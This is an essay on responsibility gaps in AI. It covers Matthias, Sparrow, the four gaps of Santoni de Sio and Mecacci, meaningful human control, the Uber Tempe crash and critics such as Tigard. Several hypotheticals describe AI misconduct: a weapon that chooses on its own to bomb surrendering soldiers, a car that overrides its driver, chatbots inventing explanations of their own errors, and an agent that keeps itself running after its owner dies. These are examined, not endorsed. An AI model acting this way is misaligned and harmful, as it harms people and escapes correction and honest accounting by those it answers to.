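# Giulio Mecacci on responsibility gaps in AI, and the critics who doubt them

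## The original argument: Matthias on learning machines and Sparrow on autonomous weapons

A responsibility gap is a harm done through an AI system for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, and Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued against autonomous weapons based on much the same worry. Both think the gap is real, but Daniel Tigard denies that it exists. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, leaves open whether it exists but doubts that it would be much to worry about. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept the problem and argue that it is at least four problems with different causes.

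### Knowledge, control and excuses

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for an outcome. She must have had control over what happened, which means roughly that she chose freely and had other options. She must also have had some awareness of what she was doing and its possible consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he caused the harm but does not seem blameworthy.

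John has an excuse, a consideration that blocks blame for an act that was wrong. Peter Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, collected everyday examples such as "He didn't know", "He couldn't help it" and "He was pushed". Someone who offers such a plea is still asking us to treat the person as a responsible adult, but not to resent him for this particular injury. Sparrow's argument relies both on pleas of this kind and on a kind Strawson kept separate, such as "He's only a child", which invites us to stop treating the person as a proper target of resentment at all.

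Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign explaining what the button does, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him, or at least not fully. A responsibility gap therefore arises only if the people involved did not know what the machine would do and were not to blame for not knowing.

### Matthias: machines that rewrite their own rules

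Matthias thinks responsibility for ordinary machines is divided clearly enough between maker and operator. The maker specifies what the machine will do, in a manual or by common understanding, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We do not blame the technician, and society bears the loss, for example through taxes or insurance. Matthias therefore accepts that blameless losses already occur, but he worries that learning machines create a growing class of them.

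His best-known example is mundane. Some elevator systems in tall office buildings already learned from the building's traffic when he wrote. Suppose that one of them leaves an important executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses a meeting and somebody loses a good deal of money. Who is responsible? The argument runs like this:

1. We can fairly blame a person for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
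2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is working. The elevator has adjusted its parameters to the traffic in this building since it left the factory.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict what it will do in a given situation. The maker may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but that says nothing about this executive on this morning.
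4. So neither of them had the control that blame requires, and it would be unjust to blame either.
5. Society must then give up one of two things: the machines, or the demand that somebody be to blame for what they do.

Matthias attributes the errors to the learning method itself. This is his answer to anyone who objects at step 2 that a machine which strands people is simply defective, and that the maker is responsible for defects. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results while it is in use. If a week-long conference takes over the 34th floor, the elevators should learn to wait there, then unlearn this when the conference leaves. Some of their trials will go badly, and a designer could not remove every possibility of error without also removing the learning.

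In 2004, Matthias set the elevator example within a broader account of how programmers lose control over their systems. The programmer of a conventional program writes and can inspect every statement, so any error is the programmer's. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, may apply them in an order its programmer did not foresee, but the programmer can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, and Matthias held that one could find out what it had learned only indirectly, by testing. A system that uses reinforcement learning keeps changing after it is tested, so the test results go out of date. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the code, so the designer no longer writes the program. Finally, some software agents and robots act out of their maker's sight, so the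 maker may learn of a fault long after the damage.

Matthias thinks a human supervisor could not close the responsibility gap, at least in the cases that interest him. He discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its builders tuned it to hardly ever miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms as a result, though a false alarm can seriously harm a patient. An expert who checked each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but these areas have no such expert. In other cases, such as a controller for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower, the machine works too fast or tracks too much for a person to supervise it.

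Step 3 seems to be the most vulnerable part of the argument. The elevator's maker cannot foresee this particular wait, but surely knows that a learning elevator will strand somebody sooner or later. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within one per cent of their best performance, this does not rule out errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. That reply is rather quick, because philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight has to be. Some say she must have foreseen exactly the kind of harm that occurred, while others say she need only have believed that someone would or might get hurt. On the second view, the maker meets the knowledge condition, and the question is whether it was reasonable to sell such an elevator at all. Matthias partly grants this too, saying that a maker who does not properly advertise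 the dangers may be responsible for selling the machine. He treats this as a separate point, but some of his critics think it is close to the whole issue.

On the choice in step 5, Matthias considers giving up the machines unrealistic. He argues that traffic control, planetary exploration and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. The gap therefore remains, and he ends by asking for changes in moral practice and law to deal with it, without saying what they should be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class him, along with Sparrow, under "fatalism", a label that fits the dilemma better than this closing request.

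The problem of many hands is an older obstacle to assigning blame. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients. Investigators traced the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that they found it hard to place the blame on a single person. Matthias's gap does not depend on how many people are involved, and would arise even if one engineer had designed, built and operated the elevator.

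### Sparrow: a war crime without a criminal

Sparrow wrote when the United States Army hoped to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. He is concerned with a future machine that chooses its targets for reasons of its own, which depend on internal states that work like beliefs and desires and that it revises as it learns. He does not say that such machines exist, only that serious people predict them, and he asks what would follow if they did. Many weapons count as autonomous because they find their own way to a target after launch, but Sparrow sees no new ethical problem in those.

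Suppose such a system directs an aircraft to bomb a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The system understands the situation and bombs them for a reason, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps to frighten the soldiers looking on. There is no targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Whom should we charge when the system does it?

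The first candidate for blame is the programmer. Sparrow agrees that the programming team is at fault if it was negligent. But if the makers told the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. His more important reason, which is close to Matthias's, is that an autonomous system can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. That is part of what "autonomous" means, and the more autonomous the system is, the weaker the programmers' connection to what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

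Sparrow also considers the commanding officer who sent the weapon out. The armed forces prefer to hold this officer responsible, and artillery provides a good precedent. An officer who orders long-range fire knows that shells may land off target, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that the comparison may well hold if "autonomous" only means "not always predictable", but he thinks it means more. In his view, the officer's orders influence a truly autonomous weapon without determining what it does. If the machine is really choosing its own targets, then holding the officer responsible means blaming one agent for another's decision. He admits that what "really choosing" means must remain somewhat mysterious, since a proper account would require a theory of free will. This admission weakens his argument, because his whole distinction between the robot and artillery depends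 on the machine really choosing.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's view, to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a fit object of praise and blame, and so of reward and punishment, and punishment has to make the punished party suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we then discovered it was innocent. Such a machine would be a person in the moral sense. It would also be useless for its original purpose of fighting wars without risking our soldiers, because it would have become one of our soldiers. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever reach this point, but his argument requires only that they will not do so in the foreseeable future.

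Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander and yet not be answerable itself. A child with a rifle makes real decisions that the commander does not control, but is too young to be blamed for them. In Strawson's terms, the commander would plead that he couldn't help it, and the child's defender that he's only a child. The comparison shows that an agent can be independent without being answerable, but it is less clear that this excuses the commander, since most people would blame someone who sends children into battle for much of what the children then do. Sparrow would presumably reply that the commander is guilty of using children, which is a different crime from each of the killings.

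Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but doubts that the requirement would last. Battles are getting faster, radio links are easy targets, and once one country fields weapons that don't need approval, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Besides, a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is already relying on the machine's judgement.

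### Why someone must answer for each death

To show that using the weapon would be wrong, Sparrow needs a further premise, which he takes from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with how armies may fight. He says a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths of the enemies killed in it, and above all for the deaths of civilians. Isolated accidents for which nobody is to blame are regrettable and unavoidable, and they do not violate this condition. A weapon violates it if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody using them takes responsibility for who in particular dies.

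Sparrow gives two arguments for the just-war premise. The first is that we owe even our enemies enough respect that somebody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them; otherwise we are treating them like vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. The second is that if nobody can be identified as responsible for war crimes, nobody can be prosecuted for them, and Sparrow expects that to be disastrous for the way people fight. This second argument depends on what deters people from committing war crimes, and it would weaken if robots turned out to commit far fewer crimes than soldiers do. Such a finding would not affect the argument from respect, which is therefore the stronger of the two for anyone who shares the intuition behind it. Königs does not think the just-war premise is sound.

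An army could decree that the officer will answer for whatever the weapon does. That would formally satisfy the condition, but the army would be punishing officers for things they did not control. Sparrow therefore concludes that deploying the weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer, and that armies should not deploy it for the foreseeable future.

Matthias presents a choice about whether to keep the machines and assumes that society will, but Sparrow would give them up. Sparrow can take this position because he is writing about killing in war, where his rule is that no one may act unless someone can be held answerable. No comparable rule covers elevators, since nobody thinks running one is wrong just because no one is to blame when it arrives late.

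Matthias and Sparrow also differ, less visibly, over what excuses people from responsibility. For Matthias, it is enough that nobody could predict or control the machine's behaviour. Sparrow's remarks on artillery suggest that unpredictability alone may not excuse the person who used the weapon, since that person accepted the risk in using it. If that is right, the same reasoning seems to apply to elevators, and Matthias's operator looks much less innocent. Sparrow's own argument avoids this problem, but only for machines that choose in some richer sense.

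Sparrow later used a less demanding definition of autonomy. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he counts a weapon as autonomous if it can pick out and attack targets without human oversight and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why. He restates the argument from responsibility, and still thinks that a responsibility gap, where there is one, would mean that the commander fails to acknowledge the humanity of the dead. But he calls the argument controversial and suspects that it depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than this one. He writes that some of the weapons then being planned would probably have no agency at all, and that one should arguably see them as carrying out the intentions of whoever commands their use.

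He still wants a treaty banning these weapons, but now rests the case on respect alone, which doesn't require a responsibility gap. He argues that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt for their humanity, even when a commander is plainly responsible for sending it. He grants that what counts as contempt is partly a matter of convention, as it is with the treatment of corpses, and points to a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill.

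## Mecacci and Santoni de Sio: four gaps instead of one

Giulio Mecacci is an associate professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where he works on how people can keep enough control over AI systems to stay responsible for them. He wrote the 2021 paper on the four gaps with Filippo Santoni de Sio. By their own account, Santoni de Sio outlined the main concept and led the writing, while both developed the ideas and revised the text.

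Santoni de Sio and Mecacci start from the idea that "responsibility" means several things. When a hospital asks who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, it may be looking for someone to blame, someone who can explain what happened, or someone whose job is to stop it happening again. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility and think AI can open a gap in each, for different reasons.

### The four gaps

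In their example of a culpability gap, a driver uses a car with an automated driving system, and the car hits someone. One company built the car, another supplied its digital systems, and a third supplied the machine learning, which also draws on data from other drivers. Government agencies set the technical standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. The crash was avoidable, but no individual involved could reasonably have predicted or prevented it, so everyone has a legitimate excuse. The gap arises partly from the problem of many hands and partly because the software keeps learning and is hard to inspect, which makes it difficult for any of these people to know what the car will do.

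When nobody can be blamed for a harm, victims are less likely to get compensation. They also have nobody to resent and may look for a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the more easily the people who design, regulate and operate a system can escape blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm. They argue for this claim without measuring it, and Königs disputes it. It is not obviously true, because an excuse is legitimate only if the person could not reasonably have done better, and in that case it isn't clear what extra care the threat of blame would have produced. The claim is more plausible over a longer period, since people who expect to be excused may stop looking for risks they would otherwise have found.

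People also answer for their actions in less threatening ways. A friend who asks why you turned down a job usually wants to understand you, not to blame you. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the expectation that we answer such questions moral accountability. A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain to one another why they did what they did with an AI system. Their example is a doctor who diagnoses patients with the help of a deep learning system trained on well-established cases. Neither the doctor nor, to a large extent, the system's designers can see how it tells a positive case from a negative one, so she can't tell her patient why she thinks he is ill.

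Companies also create moral accountability gaps when they hide the workings of systems that their own engineers understand, because they fear industrial espionage and want to tie customers to their services. These gaps reduce trust. They also have a practical effect, since people who expect to be asked for their reasons tend to think harder beforehand. A moral accountability gap can exist without a culpability gap. If the doctor relied on a system that she knew was unreliable, we can blame her for the wrong diagnosis even though she can't explain it.

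Public officials have a stricter duty to explain themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a definition from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens: an official must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, which can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. A public accountability gap opens when public bodies cannot explain and justify AI-aided decisions to citizens. Much of the cause is organisational. A case manager once met the claimant and used her own discretion. With an automated system, much of that discretion moves to the programmers who turn the legislation into software and the analysts who collect the data. These people often work for private contractors, who do not answer to voters and may not want to disclose how their product works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which contractors could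 not or would not explain mistakes made by the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Agencies also share data, so a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may struggle to find out whom to ask. These problems can arise without machine learning, from an ordinary program with a bad specification.

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, whereas blame and explanation come after the event. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design, run or use AI are unaware of this duty, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it. One example is the manager of a technology company who believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it is not her job to limit their effects on people's privacy or political freedom. Another is a group of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but who lack the training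 to do so or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Engineers are especially prone to this gap, because many work between universities and companies and have no settled idea of whether they are scientists, technicians or business people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believe that nobody had treated this as a responsibility gap before.

This is understandable, because the manager has a duty and neglects it, so it is odd to say that responsibility is missing. In the original sense of the term, there would be a gap only if her sincere belief excused her, and many people would say that someone in her position ought to know better. The best reason for including her case is its connection with blame. If a company teaches its staff what a system cannot do, and that harm to outsiders is their concern, they can't later plead ignorance. Closing the active responsibility gap would therefore remove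 many of the excuses that make up the culpability gap, and most of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend relies on this.

### The quarrel with Matthias and Sparrow

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias and Sparrow were both writing only about the culpability gap. This is a fair reading of Matthias, but Sparrow's concern was somewhat wider. He also wanted the families of the dead to get an explanation, which is a matter of accountability.

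Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both parts of "fatalism", the view that the gap is new and intractable. Companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps, through the problem of many hands, long before machine learning. This only partly answers Matthias, whose gap does not depend on many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also accept that machine learning adds a new kind of opacity, so the disagreement over novelty is only about how much of the problem is new.

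The disagreement about intractability is more fundamental. Suppose a properly trained military commander knows that a weapon is unpredictable but sends it on a mission anyway, and it unlawfully kills civilians. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that he can be culpable because he chose to deploy it knowing this. They say the same of a car company's manager, or the head of a road safety agency, who lets a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. They find it harder to call the developers culpable, since developers have less power over such decisions.

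Sparrow's remarks on artillery suggest that he would agree with them about many weapons. But he worries about autonomous weapons because they make their own decisions, and he denies that unpredictability is what makes them special. Armies want smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than dumb ones. Sparrow remarks that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, although the commander does not control the child. A commander who knew that his weapon was unpredictable is therefore no counterexample to Sparrow's argument.

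Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid the idea of machine autonomy because they consider it very controversial and a distraction from more urgent problems. This is sensible for the simpler weapons that Sparrow discussed in 2016, but it means they have answered a weaker argument than the one he made in 2007.

The example also depends on the commander having done something wrong. If the weapon had passed demanding tests, and he had good reason to expect it to kill fewer civilians than his soldiers would, he was arguably right to use it. When it kills civilians anyway, he seems to have an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would not deny this, since they accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. So they have shown only that many apparent gaps would close if people knew more about the systems they use.

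### Tracking and tracing

Their remedy is meaningful human control, a standard that began in the debate on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, recount in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024) that the British campaign group Article 36 began circulating the phrase in 2013. Many governments liked it, partly because it did not force them to define "autonomy" or to ban every weapon that has some. The word "meaningful" excludes cases such as an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, because she takes part in the process without controlling anything that matters.

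The philosophical version comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory in the free will debate, due to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person controls what she does if her way of deciding is her own and responds to reasons. They then asked something similar of a whole system of people, machines and organisations. In the 2021 version, the system has to meet two conditions:

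- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows well enough what it can and cannot do. The same person also understands that others may fairly hold her to account for it, and is able to live up to that role.

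Tracing can fail because knowledge and duty belong to different people. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) give the example of a carmaker that knows the limits of its driving system and of the people who will supervise it, but uses its terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to the drivers. The driver accepts the responsibility and badly overestimates the car's abilities.

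Most of that paper is about tracking, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make usable for engineers. They arrange human reasons on a scale according to how closely each bears on the machine's behaviour. The nearest are intentions such as braking or steering right, followed by plans such as getting home safely, and then social norms and laws. They apply the scale to a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on "autopilot" after the car failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's nearest reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked, but not to his plan of arriving alive. It missed the lorry, and it could neither detect that he was not ready to take over nor respond by stopping in the emergency lane.

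Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to what people want overall. They sketch a simple rule under which such a car obeys the driver's immediate intention unless that intention conflicts with a more distant reason. In one of their stories, a tired man called John comes upon a wreck and tries to drive past it. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help.

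It is strange to call this human control when the human in the car has just lost control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that they are not advocating John's car, and that reasonable people may disagree about the moral and political question of which reasons a system should track. That reply is honest, but it leaves much unresolved. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* requires the system to track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action, and holds that a version of the standard that tracks the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic.

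In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that many autonomous systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control. They mention machines in surroundings whose moral features are too hard for them to interpret, such as present-day battlefields, and learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that may not demonstrably track anyone's reasons. The first description fits Sparrow's bomber, and the second could well fit some of Matthias's machines. For such systems, the standard of meaningful human control amounts to a reason not to use them. Sparrow recommended this restraint, but Matthias thought society would never accept it. Some disagreement with the fatalists about blame remains, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can still say that a commander who knew all this and deployed the weapon is culpable.

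Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the word "solutionism" for the hope that new technical or legal tools alone will close the gap. They discuss one technical tool, explainable AI, which lets a user study how a system turns inputs into outputs. They think it is not enough, because experts may be able to explain a very complex system only slowly and after an accident, too late to help anyone foresee what it would do. It is also not always necessary, since the commander is culpable precisely because he knew he could not predict what his weapon would do.

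Lawmakers have considered no-fault compensation schemes and "electronic personhood", which would give the AI system itself legal duties. These measures would settle who pays, but not who was responsible or how to prevent the next accident, and a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Liability also depends on provable harm, so an engineer who takes a reckless risk faces no penalty if no harm results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that some of these measures might form part of a larger plan, but that plan would also have to change how organisations train and motivate people.

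### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the backup driver. The car's sensing system had failed, but she could have braked, so on an ordinary view of control she was in charge.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find that too simple. Under the tracking condition, they ask whose plans the car's behaviour reflected. Uber had decided to test features on public roads before they were safe, so as to develop them faster. The Arizona authorities had made the tests possible because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both seem to bear some of the moral blame, and both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation. The tracing condition also raises the question of whether anyone had properly studied and trained the ability of backup drivers like Vasquez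 to supervise a car that mostly drives itself. If nobody had, blaming her alone looks like scapegoating.

This analysis identifies three culprits, so the case does not have a culpability gap. It shows that blame can fall on the person nearest the machine while more powerful people avoid it. It is less helpful for dividing the blame. The car's behaviour presumably also reflected the plans of Uber's investors, and we cannot decide from tracking alone where to stop assigning blame.

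In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote that the law had considered Vasquez negligent and liable for the death, but at that point prosecutors had only charged her. She was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Prosecutors accused her of being distracted by her phone, which she had denied using, and the federal accident investigators also named a failure on her part as the main cause. The homicide charge never reached a verdict. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence can become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation, whereas negligent homicide carries at least a year in prison, according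 to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Endangerment is the crime of exposing someone to a serious risk, so she was not convicted of causing the death.

### The taxonomy in 2025 and 2026

Other writers have taken up the phrase "responsibility gap" more readily than the division into four. Even Abbink and colleagues, who include Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, cite the 2021 paper for a single definition of a gap as a situation where it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility to people for an undesired event.

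*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), also cites the paper without separating the gaps. They are most concerned about an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there is no owner to sue. They propose treating the agent itself as a legal person, much as maritime law allows a court to arrest a ship. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had warned against relying on this kind of tool, because it draws attention away from the people who ought to prevent the harm. Leibo and colleagues could reply that no such person is left in their example, but somebody built and released the agent, and under the tracing condition we would look at that decision.

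Longo (2026) sets out all four gaps in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms that help rescuers after disasters, and argues that appointing a human supervisor closes none of them. Unless the supervisor has real power over the swarm and understands what it is doing, she merely takes the blame for failures that other people caused. The control standard is also still in use at Delft, where Suryana (2026) wrote a dissertation on it, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

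Longo also reports that some scholars consider meaningful human control incomplete unless both a system's operators and the people it affects can contest what it does. This criticism seems right at least for the public accountability gap. Tracing requires that some official be able to explain a decision about welfare benefits, but Bovens's definition also requires a forum that can question the official and pass judgement. An official who understands the software perfectly may still have no power to reopen the claimant's case.

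## Tigard and others who deny that there is a gap

Daniel Tigard, then at the Technical University of Munich, thinks that AI opens no responsibility gap, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it opens at least four. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard disagrees with both pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI because of the gap, and optimists, who hope to bridge it, because he thinks both are wrong to assume that the technology has created one.

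### Responsibility as a flexible practice

Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Tigard holds that there are several kinds of responsibility. He adopts three "faces" of it from the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker. An action is attributable to a person if it expresses her character. She is answerable for it if she could say why she did it instead of something else. She is accountable for it if we can fairly respond with blame or sanctions. *Owning Decisions* explains that accountability usually requires knowledge and control. A surgeon who chose the riskier of two operations for good reasons is answerable for her choice if the patient dies, but we may have no reason to blame her.

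Tigard uses "accountability" differently from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. His term concerns blame, so it corresponds to culpability in their four-gap account, while their "moral accountability" is closer to his "answerability".

Tigard thinks we already use these practices flexibly enough to cope with unpredictable machines. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, report two of his examples. We hold people to account when their dogs bite, although dogs are unpredictable and not responsible themselves. We also ask adults for their reasons, although implicit biases often prevent them from giving adequate ones. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to destroy responsibility, human beings would have very little of it.

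Danaher (2022) summarises Tigard's central argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Suppose a machine harms someone and is not itself a fitting target for blame. If we can trace responsibility to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target, so the demand for one is misplaced and again there is no gap.

Matthias's elevator example shows the force of this point. If the maker concealed the risk of long waits, the executive on the 34th floor can blame the maker. If everyone involved did all that she could reasonably ask, she has had bad luck, like a passenger whose train stops for a fallen tree. She may badly want someone to blame, but that doesn't show that there is a responsibility gap.

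In the second half of the either/or, Tigard still grants most of Matthias's claim that nobody could fairly be blamed. If a responsibility gap is simply a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, Tigard has described one and argued that we should not mind it. Tigard (2021) comes close to saying so in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, where he writes that it will be difficult to hold anyone to account for technological harms because very often nobody deserves a response such as punishment.

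Tigard's either/or argument also seems not to work against Sparrow, who doesn't insist on finding someone to blame afterwards. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can fittingly be blamed, the army should not have sent the weapon. To resist that conclusion, Tigard would have to reject Sparrow's premise about just war, and his argument gives no reason to do so.

### What a machine could answer for

Tigard's more controversial claim is that we can hold machines themselves responsible in some limited ways. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) looks for ways of holding many different kinds of thing responsible, and admits that these fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. One way is to correct a system so that it does better in future. Sparrow had objected that punishment must make the punished party suffer. Tigard notes that we fine corporations, which are unlikely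 to respond with the right feelings either.

The comparison with corporations is partly fair, but a fine also affects people who can run the company differently. Correcting a machine puts no such pressure on its makers. In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) similarly object that debugging a faulty neural network is appropriate but does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Tigard himself expects sanctions to work less well on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

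Tigard has more hope for answerability. When an algorithm denies someone a loan, a job or parole, even its designers may not know why. He proposes that at least robotic assistants and personal AI programs should be able to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. He grants that machines do not have reasons in the sense humans do. Part of his concern is that people surrounded by devices they can't question may come to feel cut off from the world.

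A response can satisfy that need without being true. Vallor and Vierkant point out that systems such as ChatGPT often make things up when asked to explain their own mistakes. Someone who wants to challenge a loan refusal needs the actual reasons for it. A fluent but invented answer could leave her worse off than no answer would, because she would waste her appeal on the wrong point.

### What justifies the practices

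Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that knowledge and control are not what makes AI special, but they object that he does not clearly explain why our practices of holding people responsible are justified. We do go on demanding reasons from people with implicit biases, but the philosophers he cites on this point regard this as a problem. Psychological research suggests that people are often unaware of what moves them and invent reasons afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant admit that researchers still dispute how well many of these findings replicate. Some philosophers nevertheless infer that we should reconsider whether humans are responsible at all, so comparing people to opaque machines could undermine blaming people as easily as it could support blaming machines.

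Vallor and Vierkant fill this hole with a theory from Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, on which holding people responsible is justified because it helps make them responsible. Parents who reproach a teenager for breaking a promise treat her as slightly more mature than she is, and she matures as a result. A new practice for AI would likewise be justified only if it produced more responsible behaviour over time.

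Vallor and Vierkant justify blame by its power to improve people, but they doubt that blaming the people behind AI would easily do so. Blame improves people because they are vulnerable to one another. They can feel guilt, and they depend on the goodwill of those they have hurt. Software has no such feelings, and large organisations often shield the people behind it from those it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. Tigard could adopt their justification without giving up much, but he could no longer dismiss the gap by analysing the concept of responsibility. He would need evidence that blaming the makers of AI changes what they do.

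Søgaard and Stamatiou also deny that technology has created a gap, but they argue from foreseeability. In one of their examples, a neural spam filter catches an email telling a parent that their child has tested positive for HIV. The child is never treated and dies. Developers start training such a network from random numbers, feed it random batches of data, and end with one of a vast number of imperfect solutions. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that developers therefore can't separate its foreseeable mistakes from its unforeseeable ones, and must be responsible for all of them or for none. They then argue that human beings can't draw this line for their own actions either, so AI is no worse than what we already had.

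This argument depends heavily on the definition of "foreseeable". Søgaard and Stamatiou count an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability. A drunk driver will probably get home safely, so by that definition a crash would be unforeseeable, yet hardly anyone would excuse him for it. If blame requires only that a person should have recognised a serious risk, the responsibility of the spam filter's developers is no longer all or nothing, and we can ask whether they should have let it hide medical letters.

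### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that these philosophers disagree about gaps because they disagree about an older question, whether being responsible comes before being held responsible or after. On the first view, facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, determine whether she is responsible, and we are right to blame her only if we get those facts right. On the second view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, responsibility consists in our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame.

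Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow in the first camp, because he looks for an agent with the right capacities and finds none. Johannes Himmelreich belongs there too, although he denies that there is a gap. He thinks a commander who cannot control the harm done by an autonomous weapon still controls the risk of it. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard in the second camp, which starts from our practices, and they found nobody in it who believes in a gap. These different starting points explain why Tigard and Sparrow seem not to address each other's arguments. If our practices determine who is responsible, a new machine is a reason to adjust the practices, and it is hard to see how there could be a gap in responsibility.

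Starting from our practices, however, seems to imply that toddlers would become responsible if most people began to blame them. Defenders of the second view usually reply that a response must also be fitting. Tigard needs this idea as well, since his either/or depends on whether there is a *fitting* target for blame. But if someone is a fitting target partly because she knew enough and had enough control, then responsibility again depends on Matthias's conditions, and his question about learning machines still needs an answer.

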